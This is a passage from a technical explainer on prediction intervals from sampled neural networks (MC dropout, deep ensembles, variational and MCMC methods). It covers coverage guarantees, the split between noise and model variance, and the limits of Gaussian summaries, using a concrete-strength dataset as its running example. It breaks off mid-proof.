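# Prediction intervals from sampled neural networks, and why their coverage is not guaranteed

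## What does a 95% interval from a neural network promise?

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a value not yet observed, with a probability chosen in advance. The value could be, for example, the compressive strength of a concrete block, which is the pressure at which the hardened block fails and depends on its recipe and age. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007) is a public table of 1,030 mixes. Each row lists the age in days, the amounts of seven ingredients (cement, slag, fly ash, water, superplasticizer, coarse and fine aggregate), and the strength in megapascals (MPa). A neural network trained on this table predicts a single strength for a new mix, say 40 MPa, and an engineer can't judge from that number alone whether 30 MPa would be surprising.

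One way to get a prediction interval from a neural network is to train or sample many versions of it, fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to their pooled predictions, and read off a 95% interval, such as 28 to 52 MPa. Without strong assumptions, no theorem guarantees that 95% of mixes will have strengths inside their intervals, and the share can fall well below 95% on mixes unlike those in the table.

The width in this example is realistic. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trained groups of five networks on the concrete data and pooled their predictions. On mixes held out of training, the pooled prediction had a root-mean-square error of 6.03 MPa. Going two such errors either side of 40 MPa gives an interval of about 28 to 52 MPa.

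### The function and the noise

Predicting a number y from inputs x is the task statisticians call regression. The usual starting point is the equation

y = f(x) + ε

Here x stands for the eight inputs of a mix, f(x) for the average strength of all mixes that share those inputs, and ε for noise, which is whatever makes two batches from the same recipe fail at different pressures. The network supplies only an estimate of f(x); call it f̂(x). Heskes (1997), in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, splits the error on a new sample accordingly:

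y − f̂(x) = [f(x) − f̂(x)] + ε

More data or better training can shrink the bracket. Neither can shrink ε.

The variance of ε is the noise variance, often called aleatoric in the literature. Uncertainty about f is called epistemic, and it is usually measured by the model variance, which is the variance of the mean predictions across the many versions of the network at one input. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that this split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the inputs. For example, the concrete table has no column for curing temperature, so any difference in strength that comes from temperature counts as noise. Adding the column would move that difference into f.

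### Three intervals for one mix

Keep the estimate of 40 MPa, and suppose that the error in the estimate of f(x) has a standard deviation of about 3 MPa and the noise one of about 5.2 MPa. (Together they make the 6 MPa above, because variances of independent errors add.)

A **confidence interval** gives a range for f(x), the average strength of the recipe, and here it might run from 34 to 46. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) defines a 95% confidence interval by what would happen if we collected a new dataset, trained the network again and rebuilt the interval many times. The interval would contain the true f(x) in 95% of these repetitions. The 95% therefore describes the procedure, and any one interval, such as 34 to 46, either contains the true average or doesn't.

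A 95% **credible interval** for f(x) is a range that contains f(x) with 95% probability, given the observed data. This is probably what the engineer wanted to know. Computing the interval requires a model and a prior, which describes what was plausible before seeing the data. A different prior gives a different range from the same 1,030 rows. One can also build a credible interval for y by including the noise.

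A **prediction interval** is a range for y, the strength of the next block tested, so it has to allow for noise as well as uncertainty about f. Here it runs from 28 to 52. Heskes points out that a prediction interval always contains the corresponding confidence interval. A manager choosing between two recipes for a year's production cares mostly about f(x), while an inspector who will crush one block needs the prediction interval. With unlimited data and a network able to learn the true function, the confidence interval would shrink toward a single point, but the prediction interval would narrow only to about 30 to 50 because the noise would remain.

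Someone who mistakes the 34-to-46 range for a prediction interval and checks it against crushed blocks will find only about 68% of the blocks inside it, assuming roughly Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 6 MPa. The interval may still be good for its intended purpose.

### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

The idea of drawing many versions of a network comes largely from Bayesian statistics, which uses probability to describe uncertainty about the network's weights w (the numbers that training adjusts).

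The prior is the distribution over weights before any data. A common choice makes every weight an independent Gaussian around zero with some variance s²:

p(w) = N(w; 0, s²I)

Neal (1994) pointed out in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, that a prior over a network's weights has no obvious relation to what people know about the subject being modeled. For example, a concrete engineer knows that extra water weakens a mix, but has no opinion on what weight number 312 should be.

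The posterior is the distribution over weights after seeing the training data D, and Bayes' rule gives it:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The factor p(D | w) is the probability of the observed strengths if w were the right weights. Multiplying by it shifts probability toward weights that fit the table better.

The posterior predictive distribution is the resulting forecast for a new y. It averages the forecasts of all possible networks, each with its posterior probability as its weight in the average:

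p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

If very different weights remain plausible, the forecast is wide. Gillis and Trappenberg note that as the data grow without limit, the posterior concentrates and the model variance vanishes. The posterior is intractable for all but the simplest networks, so in practice people draw a modest number of weight settings from it, or from an approximation to it, and average over them. Each draw is called a sampled network. The term also covers each member of an ensemble, a group of networks that differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data.

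A 95% interval from the posterior predictive distribution contains 95% of that distribution by construction, but it may not contain the next block's strength 95% of the time. *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) sets out both statements. In the Bayesian statement, the data are fixed and the probability is over y as the model forecasts it. In the long-run statement, the probability is over fresh datasets and fresh observations from the real source, whatever that source is. Deliu and Liseo relay the criticism that Bayesian intervals easily come out too narrow or too wide unless the model is correctly specified, which it rarely is. They go further and call it a form of misrepresentation to give a probabilistic reading to intervals that lack long-run validity. A convinced Bayesian can reply that the interval was never a statement about repeated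 trials. That seems fair for a personal judgement about a single case, but it is a poor answer to someone who buys concrete by the truckload and cares how often the intervals are wrong. Sluijterman and colleagues observe that researchers commonly test Bayesian intervals by frequency anyway.

### Coverage on average, coverage here

Coverage is the long-run idea made exact. Write C(x) for the interval that a method returns at input x after training on n points, and let 1 − α be the nominal level, so that α = 0.05 for a 95% interval. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set out two definitions. Marginal coverage at the level 1 − α requires

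P{ Y ∈ C(X) } ≥ 1 − α

where the probability runs over the training data and over a new pair (X, Y). Conditional coverage requires

P{ Y ∈ C(X) | X = x } ≥ 1 − α

for (almost) every single x. In both cases Barber and colleagues demand that the inequality hold for every possible distribution of the data, which makes the guarantee "distribution-free".

Intervals can cover 95% of all inputs but a much smaller share of a particular group. Suppose 1,000 new concrete mixes arrive, 100 of them heavy in fly ash. The intervals contain the measured strength for 890 of the 900 ordinary mixes and 60 of the 100 fly-ash mixes. Overall coverage is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, but a builder who works only with fly-ash mixes gets 60%. If a group makes up a share π of all inputs and the intervals cover every input outside it, the group's coverage can fall to 1 − α/π while average coverage stays at 1 − α. For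 95% intervals, that minimum is 50% for a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs and zero for one that makes up a twentieth. This is why the doctor in an example from Barber and colleagues can make forecasts that are right for 95% of patients but for none of those under 25.

Prediction bands for real patients can also have the right coverage overall but too little in some groups. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to forecast biomarkers in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. They set the width of the bands by conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out cases to guarantee marginal coverage. Overall coverage matched the nominal level. But among visits by patients with severe symptoms (a score above 4 on a standard dementia scale), the 90% bands contained the truth 82.5% of the time and the 95% bands 87.5% of the time.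 These figures are weak evidence on their own, because they rest on 40 visits and three more hits would have brought either one up to its nominal level. The evidence across groups is stronger. Coverage in the subgroups at high genetic or clinical risk fell short by 6.1 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 8.9, while the demographic subgroups had no shortfall on average.

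Guaranteed conditional coverage would prevent all this, but no method can guarantee it for every distribution and still return intervals of useful length.

What a published test reports is usually a third quantity, the share of one test set that the intervals cover:

(number of test points with y inside C(x)) / (number of test points)

*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) uses this share to estimate marginal coverage. The estimate is noisy when the test set is small. If a tenth of the concrete table (103 mixes) is held out, a method whose true coverage is 95% typically scores between 91% and 99%, and a method whose true coverage is 92% can easily score 95%. The share also comes from a single training run, whereas marginal coverage averages over training sets as well as test points.

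Coverage means little without the width of the intervals. An interval from zero to 1,000 MPa would cover practically every block of concrete. A program that ignores the mix and returns the entire number line 19 times out of 20, at random, and an empty interval otherwise has exactly 95% coverage, marginal and conditional, for every distribution, but its intervals are useless. Kompa and colleagues therefore report the average width next to the coverage and, between two methods with equal coverage, prefer the narrower. They measure width in standard deviations of the training targets, so that results for concrete can be compared with results for house prices. In their tests, high coverage and large width typically came together, so a method with better coverage may just have produced wider intervals.

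### What counts as a new input

All these probabilities take for granted that the new mix comes from somewhere in particular. The weakest useful assumption about that is exchangeability. Data points are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when someone reorders them:

(Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) for every reordering σ

where each Z is a pair (x, y) and the last one is the new case. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this, and so do some dependent ones. If a researcher shuffles the 1,030 rows and sets 103 aside, those 103 are exchangeable with the rest by construction, however haphazardly the table came together.

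A "new input" can be a fresh draw from the same source as the training data, or it can come from somewhere else. In the second case there is a distribution shift, meaning that the data met in use have a different distribution from the training data. For example, the ages in the concrete table run from 1 to 365 days, so a ten-year-old bridge pier is outside that range. A new cement supplier could also change f itself, even if every recorded input looks familiar.

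A change in how often a plant uses fly ash is enough to cause a distribution shift. The intervals discussed earlier covered 98.9% of ordinary mixes and 60% of fly-ash mixes. If the plant raises the share of fly-ash mixes from a tenth to half, marginal coverage falls from 95% to about 79%, even though the network, the intervals and the physics are unchanged. An engineer can therefore use a score on a shuffled test set to estimate coverage for new mixes from the same distribution, but without further argument the score is almost no help in estimating coverage after a shift.

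### Where the method comes from

In the Bayesian approach, MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) derived error bars for a network's weights and its output. At about the same time, Neal's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* proposed averaging the outputs of many networks with weights sampled from the posterior. Neal developed the sampling method further in his thesis, which Springer published as a book in 1996. In the frequentist approach, Paass's *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm* (1992) applied the bootstrap, which imitates new datasets by resampling the existing one, to forecasts for unseen inputs. Heskes used the bootstrap in 1997 to build separate confidence and prediction intervals. Both approaches required a lot of computation. Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015)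 then argued that networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, already contain an approximate posterior. Their method, MC dropout, leaves dropout on at prediction time and runs the network repeatedly, so that each pass uses a sampled network. A year later, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles, several networks trained on the same data from different random starts, as a non-Bayesian alternative.

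Prediction intervals from sampled neural networks are heuristic. They have a rationale, but no theorem guarantees their coverage without strong assumptions. Researchers in the field use the term themselves. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, for example, use the phrase "commonly used heuristic" for training several networks on squared error and taking the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty. They favour having each network learn the noise variance as well, and support this with experiments. By contrast, the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exact coverage when the relationship is linear and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance.

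Heskes treats the average of his networks as an unbiased estimate of f. He concedes that networks are biased because they smooth over sharp peaks, and that his confidence intervals will therefore generally be too narrow. He tested the method with 25 networks trained on resampled versions of 50 points from an artificial curve. Its nominal 68% prediction intervals contained 65% of 1,000 test points. Intervals from a simpler procedure, which ignored uncertainty about f and estimated the noise from errors on the training points, contained 58%. Newer methods have since attracted more theory, including several explanations of why deep ensembles work as well as they do. Sluijterman and colleagues reviewed these explanations and concluded that none fully accounts for why the intervals should have the right coverage.

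## How is the interval computed from sampled networks?

Computing the interval takes only the sampled networks and some arithmetic. For a 95% interval at an input x:

1. Obtain M sampled networks.
2. Run x through each one. Network m returns a mean μₘ, which is its estimate of f(x), and a noise variance σₘ².
3. Average the means to get the centre of the interval, μ̄ = (1/M) Σ μₘ.
4. Compute the model variance, V_model = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)², and the average noise variance, V_noise = (1/M) Σ σₘ².
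5. Report μ̄ ± 1.96 √(V_model + V_noise).

The factor 1.96 comes from the Gaussian distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (Kong, 2026) followed these steps to forecast how lesions on CT scans change in size, once with 50 passes of MC dropout and once with an ensemble of five networks.

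An ordinary regression network returns only a mean. To get σₘ² as well, people usually give the network a second output and train it to minimise

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

averaged over the training points. This is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, up to a constant. Nobody has to label the points as noisy or clean. For a given squared error the loss is lowest when σ² equals that error, so the second output grows wherever the errors stay large. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, had the network output log σ² instead, which avoids dividing by zero. A simpler option is one constant noise variance for all inputs. The original MC dropout formula of Gal and Ghahramani works this way, adding a constant to the variance of the passes.

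### Why the variances add

Imagine picking one of the M networks at random and then drawing y from a Gaussian with that network's mean and variance. The result follows a mixture of M Gaussians,

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ N(y; μₘ, σₘ²)

whose mean is μ̄. For its variance, use the fact that the average square of any random quantity equals its variance plus its squared mean. Under network m, the average square of y is therefore σₘ² + μₘ². Averaging over the networks and subtracting the squared mean of the whole mixture gives

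Var(y) = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄² = V_noise + [(1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ̄²] = V_noise + V_model

This is the law of total variance. It is exact for the mixture, even if the networks' forecasts are not Gaussian. The approximation comes only at step 5, where moment matching replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did this because the quantiles of a single Gaussian are easier to compute.

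### Five networks, with and without the noise

Suppose five networks predict the strength of a weak, young concrete mix as 10.2, 9.6, 10.9, 10.1 and 9.7 MPa, with noise variances of 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean prediction is 10.1. The squared deviations from it are 0.01, 0.25, 0.64, 0 and 0.16, so the model variance is 1.06/5 = 0.212. The noise variances average 1.0, so the total variance is 1.212 and its square root is 1.10. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of 10.1 ± 2.16, or about 7.9 to 12.3 MPa.

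Some formulas divide by M − 1 instead of M, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) does for networks that predict only a mean. Dividing by M − 1 here would raise the model variance to 0.265 and leave the interval unchanged to one decimal place.

If we leave out the noise and use only the spread of the five means, the range is 10.1 ± 1.96 × 0.46, or about 9.2 to 11.0. Even if 10.1 were exactly the average strength of this recipe, that range would contain only about 63% of the blocks. With more training data, the predictions would improve but the range would shrink, and the share of blocks inside it would fall toward zero.

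The range without the noise term is an interval for f(x), not y. Sluijterman and colleagues build a confidence interval from a deep ensemble this way, but they replace 1.96 with the matching value from a t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, because a few networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. With five networks that value is 2.78, and the range becomes 8.8 to 11.4. This range still leaves out errors that all five networks share. If the targets have no noise, as when a network imitates a deterministic computer simulation, f(x) and y are the same and the noise term isn't needed.

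The two kinds of interval are easy to mix up. The *Theory Guide* for Lightning UQ Box, an open-source library of uncertainty methods, gives one formula with the noise term and one without it for both deep ensembles and MC dropout, and labels the output "predictive uncertainty" either way. A user who picks the version without noise and multiplies by 1.96 gets a range like 9.2 to 11.0. For variational networks that learn their own noise, the guide's formula mistakenly sums the noise variances without dividing by the number of samples. Used as written, it would widen the interval in our example to about 5.6 to 14.6.

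### Where the sampled networks come from

Ideally, the M networks would be draws from the posterior, so that the mixture approximates the posterior predictive distribution. According to *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), sampling-free methods have not yet replaced averaging over draws (Monte Carlo integration) as the general approach in deep Bayesian regression. The common methods for producing the networks differ in how far they are designed to sample from the posterior.

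**Markov chain Monte Carlo** (MCMC) aims to sample the posterior directly. At each step, it proposes new weights and accepts or rejects them by a rule that, in the long run, makes it visit each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule compares only values of p(D | w) p(w), so the intractable p(D) cancels. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes new weights by simulating a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior. Given unlimited time, this method samples the true posterior, but one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

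A chain can only run for a finite time, and it may not run long enough. Izmailov and colleagues compared independent chains for an image classifier. The chains agreed on about 91% of the predicted probabilities by a standard diagnostic, although some individual weights differed greatly between chains. Intervals require agreement only on the predictions. Variants that need less computation estimate the gradient from small batches of data and usually skip the accept-or-reject step, which leaves them biased.

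A newer practice is to start several chains, each at an already trained network, and pool their samples. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describes one such sampler, which takes its starting points from a deep ensemble. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) calls these methods Bayesian deep ensembles and describes their uncertainty estimates as state-of-the-art for Bayesian networks. The chains still target the posterior, but a short chain may not move far from its starting point.

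**Variational inference** turns sampling into optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions q(w), most often an independent Gaussian for every weight, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The posterior is unknown, but the divergence splits into

KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | w)] + log p(D)

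and the last term does not depend on q. Minimising the first two terms is therefore enough. They reward weights that fit the data and penalise straying from the prior. Afterwards, drawing a sampled network just means drawing each weight from its own Gaussian. Since every weight now has a mean and a variance, the number of parameters doubles, and Valdenegro-Toro warns that the best-known version, Bayes by Backprop, fails to converge on large models. The target is the posterior, but the result is only the nearest member of the chosen family, and that family usually has a single peak.

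**MC dropout** is a variational method in which q is the distribution over weight matrices produced by randomly setting whole columns to zero in each pass. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training with weight decay approximately minimises the divergence between this q and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian reading, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and people often fix the dropout rate without using the data. The trained weights do depend on the data, so the objection applies mainly to the amount of randomness, which the dropout rate controls and which sets the width of the interval.

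**Gaussian approximations around a trained solution** start from one normally trained network with weights ŵ. The Laplace approximation, which MacKay used for his error bars, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around ŵ. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior there, the approximation is

p(w | D) ≈ N(w; ŵ, H⁻¹)

so a steep valley gives a narrow Gaussian and a flat one gives a wide Gaussian. Stochastic Weight Averaging Gaussian (SWAG) skips the curvature. As *Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* (2025) explains, it takes the weights that the optimiser passes through late in training and computes the mean and spread of the Gaussian from those. Both methods target the posterior, but only the part of it around one solution. SWAG's spread also depends on the optimiser's step size, so it need not match the posterior's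 even there.

**Deep ensembles** have no such target. They treat the M trained networks (five by default in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues) as equally likely. Researchers have argued for years about whether the result is Bayesian anyway. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) argues that it is, because replacing the posterior with equal spikes at its local peaks gives the ensemble formulas. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) also finds a link, through empirical Bayes, which learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand.

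An ensemble of standard neural networks gives a set of peaks of the posterior, not a set of samples from it. A sampler visits a broad peak more often than a narrow one of the same height, and it also visits the slopes. An ensemble gives each trained network the same weight and includes nothing between them. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) draws this distinction and notes that ensemble members do follow the posterior for linear models, unlike for standard neural networks. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) adds that exploring many solutions does not guarantee sampling from the right distribution. One repair is to fit a local distribution around each member after training and sample from those, as in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025).

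However, a method designed to approximate the posterior doesn't necessarily get closer to it than other methods do. Izmailov and colleagues used computationally intensive Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples as a reference and found that the forecasts of deep ensembles were closer to it than those of standard variational inference. Their main tests were classification problems, so this result is only suggestive for regression.

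### When one Gaussian is a poor summary

Moment matching is harmless when the networks roughly agree. In the five-network example, the fitted interval, 7.9 to 12.3, contains about 95% of the original mixture's probability. A mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians with the same standard deviation has a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and our networks' means are much closer than that.

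Now suppose half the networks predict 0 and half predict 10, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The mean is 5, the model variance is 25, and the total variance is 26, so the fitted Gaussian's 95% interval runs from about −5 to 15. The mixture gives a probability of only about 0.1% to values between 3 and 7, around the centre of this interval. The interval is also wider than necessary, since it contains practically 100% of the mixture instead of 95%.

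It can also err the other way. If nine networks out of ten predict 0 and one predicts 10, the mean is 1, the total variance is 10, and the interval runs from −5.2 to 7.2. That contains only 90% of the mixture and excludes nearly everything the tenth network forecasts. There is a floor to this kind of error. By Chebyshev's inequality, any distribution has at least 74% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. (All these are shares of the networks' own forecast, not of real measurements.)

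Gal and Ghahramani expected the predictive distribution of MC dropout to have many peaks and said that a mean and variance give only a glimpse of it. This is hard to check by sampling, because samples can miss peaks too. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, changed the prior so that they did not need to sample weights from the posterior. They allowed the inner layers only a finite list of possible settings and gave the final layer a Gaussian prior. Once the inner layers are fixed, the output is linear in the remaining weights, so Bayesian linear regression gives the exact forecast, which is Gaussian. The full posterior predictive distribution is then exactly a mixture of these Gaussians, each weighted by the prior probability of its inner setting times how well that setting explains the data.

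They first drew 200,000 inner settings at random for two-layer networks and found forecasts with several distinct peaks. With 10 input variables, up to 98% of the settings carried a weight above one in a million. With more inputs, and about as many training points as hidden units, a single setting often dominated and the forecast had one peak. They suspected that random draws were missing good settings, so they constructed 1,000 that explained the training data equally well, and several peaks appeared there too. They conclude that approximations built on one peak of the posterior are overconfident.

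Their result is exact for the model they chose, but it depends on those choices. The inputs were artificial, the noise standard deviation was a tenth of that of the targets (more noise would blur neighbouring peaks together), and the second experiment used a prior built around good solutions. Fisher and Marzouk say a continuous prior might fill the gaps between the peaks, but argue that an approximation around one good solution would still be too narrow. That seems logically right to me, but it is a problem with the sampler, not with moment matching. If a Laplace approximation finds only the networks that predict 0, its interval is about −2 to 2, and no later step can recover the prediction of 10. If the samples include both groups, moment matching keeps the full variance and loses only the shape of the distribution.

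### Skewed noise

A symmetric interval can be misleading even when the networks agree perfectly. Suppose y is a waiting time with an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are both 1, and every network predicts both numbers exactly. The formula gives an interval from −0.96 to 2.96, about a quarter of which is negative, although a waiting time can't be. The interval contains 94.8% of the waiting times, close to the intended 95%, but all the misses are long waits. These make up 5.2% of waiting times, about twice the 2.5% a user would expect above the upper limit. The shortest interval with 95% coverage runs from 0 to 3.0.

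One remedy is to have each network output a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian. *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025) uses a t distribution, which has heavier tails, to account for extreme values in the noise. On artificial data with injected outliers, it gave narrower 90% intervals than a Gaussian output while keeping the coverage. *Tukey g-and-h neural network regression for non-Gaussian data* (2024) uses an output distribution that can be skewed, but it computes the interval from one trained network, so it leaves out the uncertainty about the weights.

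*Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023) keeps the ensemble but has each member forecast a mixture of Gaussians. The score is the average negative log-likelihood on held-out data, which is lower when the forecast gives more probability to the observed values. Going from one Gaussian per member to ten improved the score from 1.07 to 0.49 on a table of yacht measurements and from 3.04 to 2.94 on the concrete table, though the concrete gain is smaller than the reported variation of about 0.1 in each score. On a table of wine ratings, the score worsened from 0.95 to 1.10. The shape of the noise therefore matters a lot for some data and hardly matters for others.

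### Reading quantiles off the samples

The Gaussian can also be skipped altogether. For each sampled network, draw many values of y from its forecast, pool the draws, sort them, and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction* (2025) describes an interval of this kind, which runs between the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the predictive distribution. The draws are nearly free, because each network has to process x only once and the rest is random number generation. One can even avoid the draws by solving numerically for the points where the mixture's cumulative distribution function,

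F(y) = (1/M) Σ Φ((y − μₘ)/σₘ)

equals 0.025 and 0.975, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Kong used this mixture function to score the forecasts, yet still built the intervals from the matched Gaussian.

The draws have to include the noise. *NOMU* (2021) mentions taking quantiles of the networks' mean predictions as an alternative to the Gaussian formula, but those quantiles are bounds for f(x) and leave out the noise. They also need far more than five networks. The five means in the concrete example run from 9.6 to 10.9, and the mean of a sixth network trained in the same way would have only a two in three chance of landing between the lowest and highest of the first five.

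In the example where the networks split between 0 and 10, the quantiles of the full mixture give an interval from −1.6 to 11.6. This interval contains 95% of the mixture's probability and is about a third shorter than the Gaussian one, but it still includes the middle, where the mixture has almost no probability. Excluding the middle requires two separate ranges, roughly −2 to 2 and 8 to 12.

Quantiles handle skewness better, but cutting off 2.5% at each end does not give the shortest interval when the distribution is skewed. For the exponential waiting time, it gives 0.03 to 3.69, about a fifth longer than the shortest one. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (2024) makes the same criticism of methods that fix the two quantiles in advance. Quantiles also can only reproduce a skew that the mixture already has. If all the networks forecast the same Gaussian, the pooled draws are Gaussian too, and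 the waiting-time interval again starts below zero.

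## Which errors does the spread of the predictions measure?

The model variance V_model measures how much the sampled networks disagree about f(x), but a correct interval for f(x) depends on the size of the error in their average, μ̄ − f(x). The range μ̄ ± 1.96 √V_model contains f(x) 95% of the time only if this error is roughly Gaussian, centred on zero, with variance V_model.

Suppose the networks' predictions for a concrete mix have a standard deviation of 1 MPa, but their average is typically off by 3 MPa. The range for f(x) then contains the true average strength only about 49% of the time. The prediction interval for the next block is less affected because it includes the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5.2 MPa, the nominal 95% interval contains the block's strength about 92% of the time.

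Samples from the exact posterior would vary by the right amount on average if the prior and the noise model were correct. Practical methods instead use networks that differ for other reasons, such as random masks or random starting weights.

### MC dropout

Take a network with a single weight w, so that its prediction at input x is wx. In each pass, dropout multiplies the input by a random number zₘ, which is 0 with probability p (the dropout rate) and 1 otherwise. It also divides by 1 − p, which keeps the average prediction at wx:

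μₘ = w x zₘ / (1 − p)

The variance of zₘ is p(1 − p), so the model variance is

V_model = (wx)² p(1 − p) / (1 − p)² = (wx)² p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and wx = 10, the variance is 11.1 and the standard deviation is 3.3. The number of training points doesn't appear in the formula, so the standard deviation is 3.3 whether w was fitted to ten points or a million.

For comparison, suppose all the training points have this same x and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The average of the targets would have a typical error of 1.6 with ten points and 0.005 with a million. The dropout spread is about twice the ten-point error and more than 600 times the million-point error.

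Dropout also biases the prediction itself. The linear-regression solution in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis (2016), implies that training with dropout rate p shrinks the prediction wx to 1 − p times its least-squares value. At p = 0.1, a prediction of 10 would therefore correspond to a true average of about 11.1, and more data would not remove the difference.

Real networks divide a prediction among many units. If ten units each contribute 1 to a prediction of 10, their variances add up to 10 × 1² × 0.111 = 1.11, and the standard deviation is 1.05 instead of the 3.3 for a single unit contributing all 10. The width depends on the dropout rate and on how training divides the prediction among units, and neither has to vary with the size of the error.

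Osband raised this objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a lemma: copying the entire dataset any number of times and retraining with the same dropout rate leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. An exact posterior would narrow, because each copy would count as new evidence. They concede that the lemma is somewhat contrived. It also assumes that the weight penalty keeps its strength relative to the average loss, whereas a fixed prior would require a weaker penalty as the data grow. Even with a weaker penalty, the dropout rate would stay the same unless it were learned from the data. *Deep Insights* shows that, in linear regression, the optimal rate then goes to zero as the data grow without limit, and the spread vanishes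 as it should.

The spread should also be larger where data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on a sine wave plus a random quadratic. The training inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted three models to 15, 50 and 150 points: a network with MC dropout at a rate of 0.15, a Gaussian process, and a Bayesian neural network sampled with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The 95% bands of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian neural network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the MC dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the MC dropout variance was again constant, although the errors inside the hole were large.

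Pooling MC dropout networks trained from different random starts did widen the band in the gap, because the networks disagreed most where data were scarce. Without dropout, the pooled band looked even more like those of the Bayesian models. This suggests that the random starts provided information about missing data that the dropout passes did not.

The experiment is limited because its problems were small and artificial and its two neural networks differed in more than their sampling method. The MC dropout network used ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a, while the sampled network used smooth tanh units. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method would take further experiments.

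### Variational inference with independent weights

Variational inference minimises KL(q ‖ posterior), which is an average over q. It therefore penalises q heavily for giving probability to weights that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for ignoring weights that the posterior allows. As a result, a q that treats the weights as independent tends to have smaller variances than the posterior.

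For example, let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ always rise together in the training data. The data then determine the sum of the weights well and their difference poorly. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian, each weight has variance 1, and the correlation between the weights is −0.9. The closest Gaussian with independent weights gives each of them a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

At the familiar input (1, 1), the posterior variance of f is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the approximation gives 0.38, which is a bit too wide. At (1, −1), which is unlike the training data, the posterior variance is 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8, but the approximation still gives 0.38. Its standard deviation there is less than a third of the correct value.

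Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that something similar happens between clusters of data. Their first theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussian weights. Take two points p and q on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a point r between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

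Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, it can be at most 0.14 at r, however far apart p and q are. People usually centre their inputs on zero, so the origin can easily lie in a gap between two clusters.

The second theorem is about MC dropout in the same kind of network, with dropout on the hidden units only. Here the variance is a convex function of x, so at any point between p and q it is no greater than the larger of the values at p and q. The proof is short. The output is

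f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x)) + b

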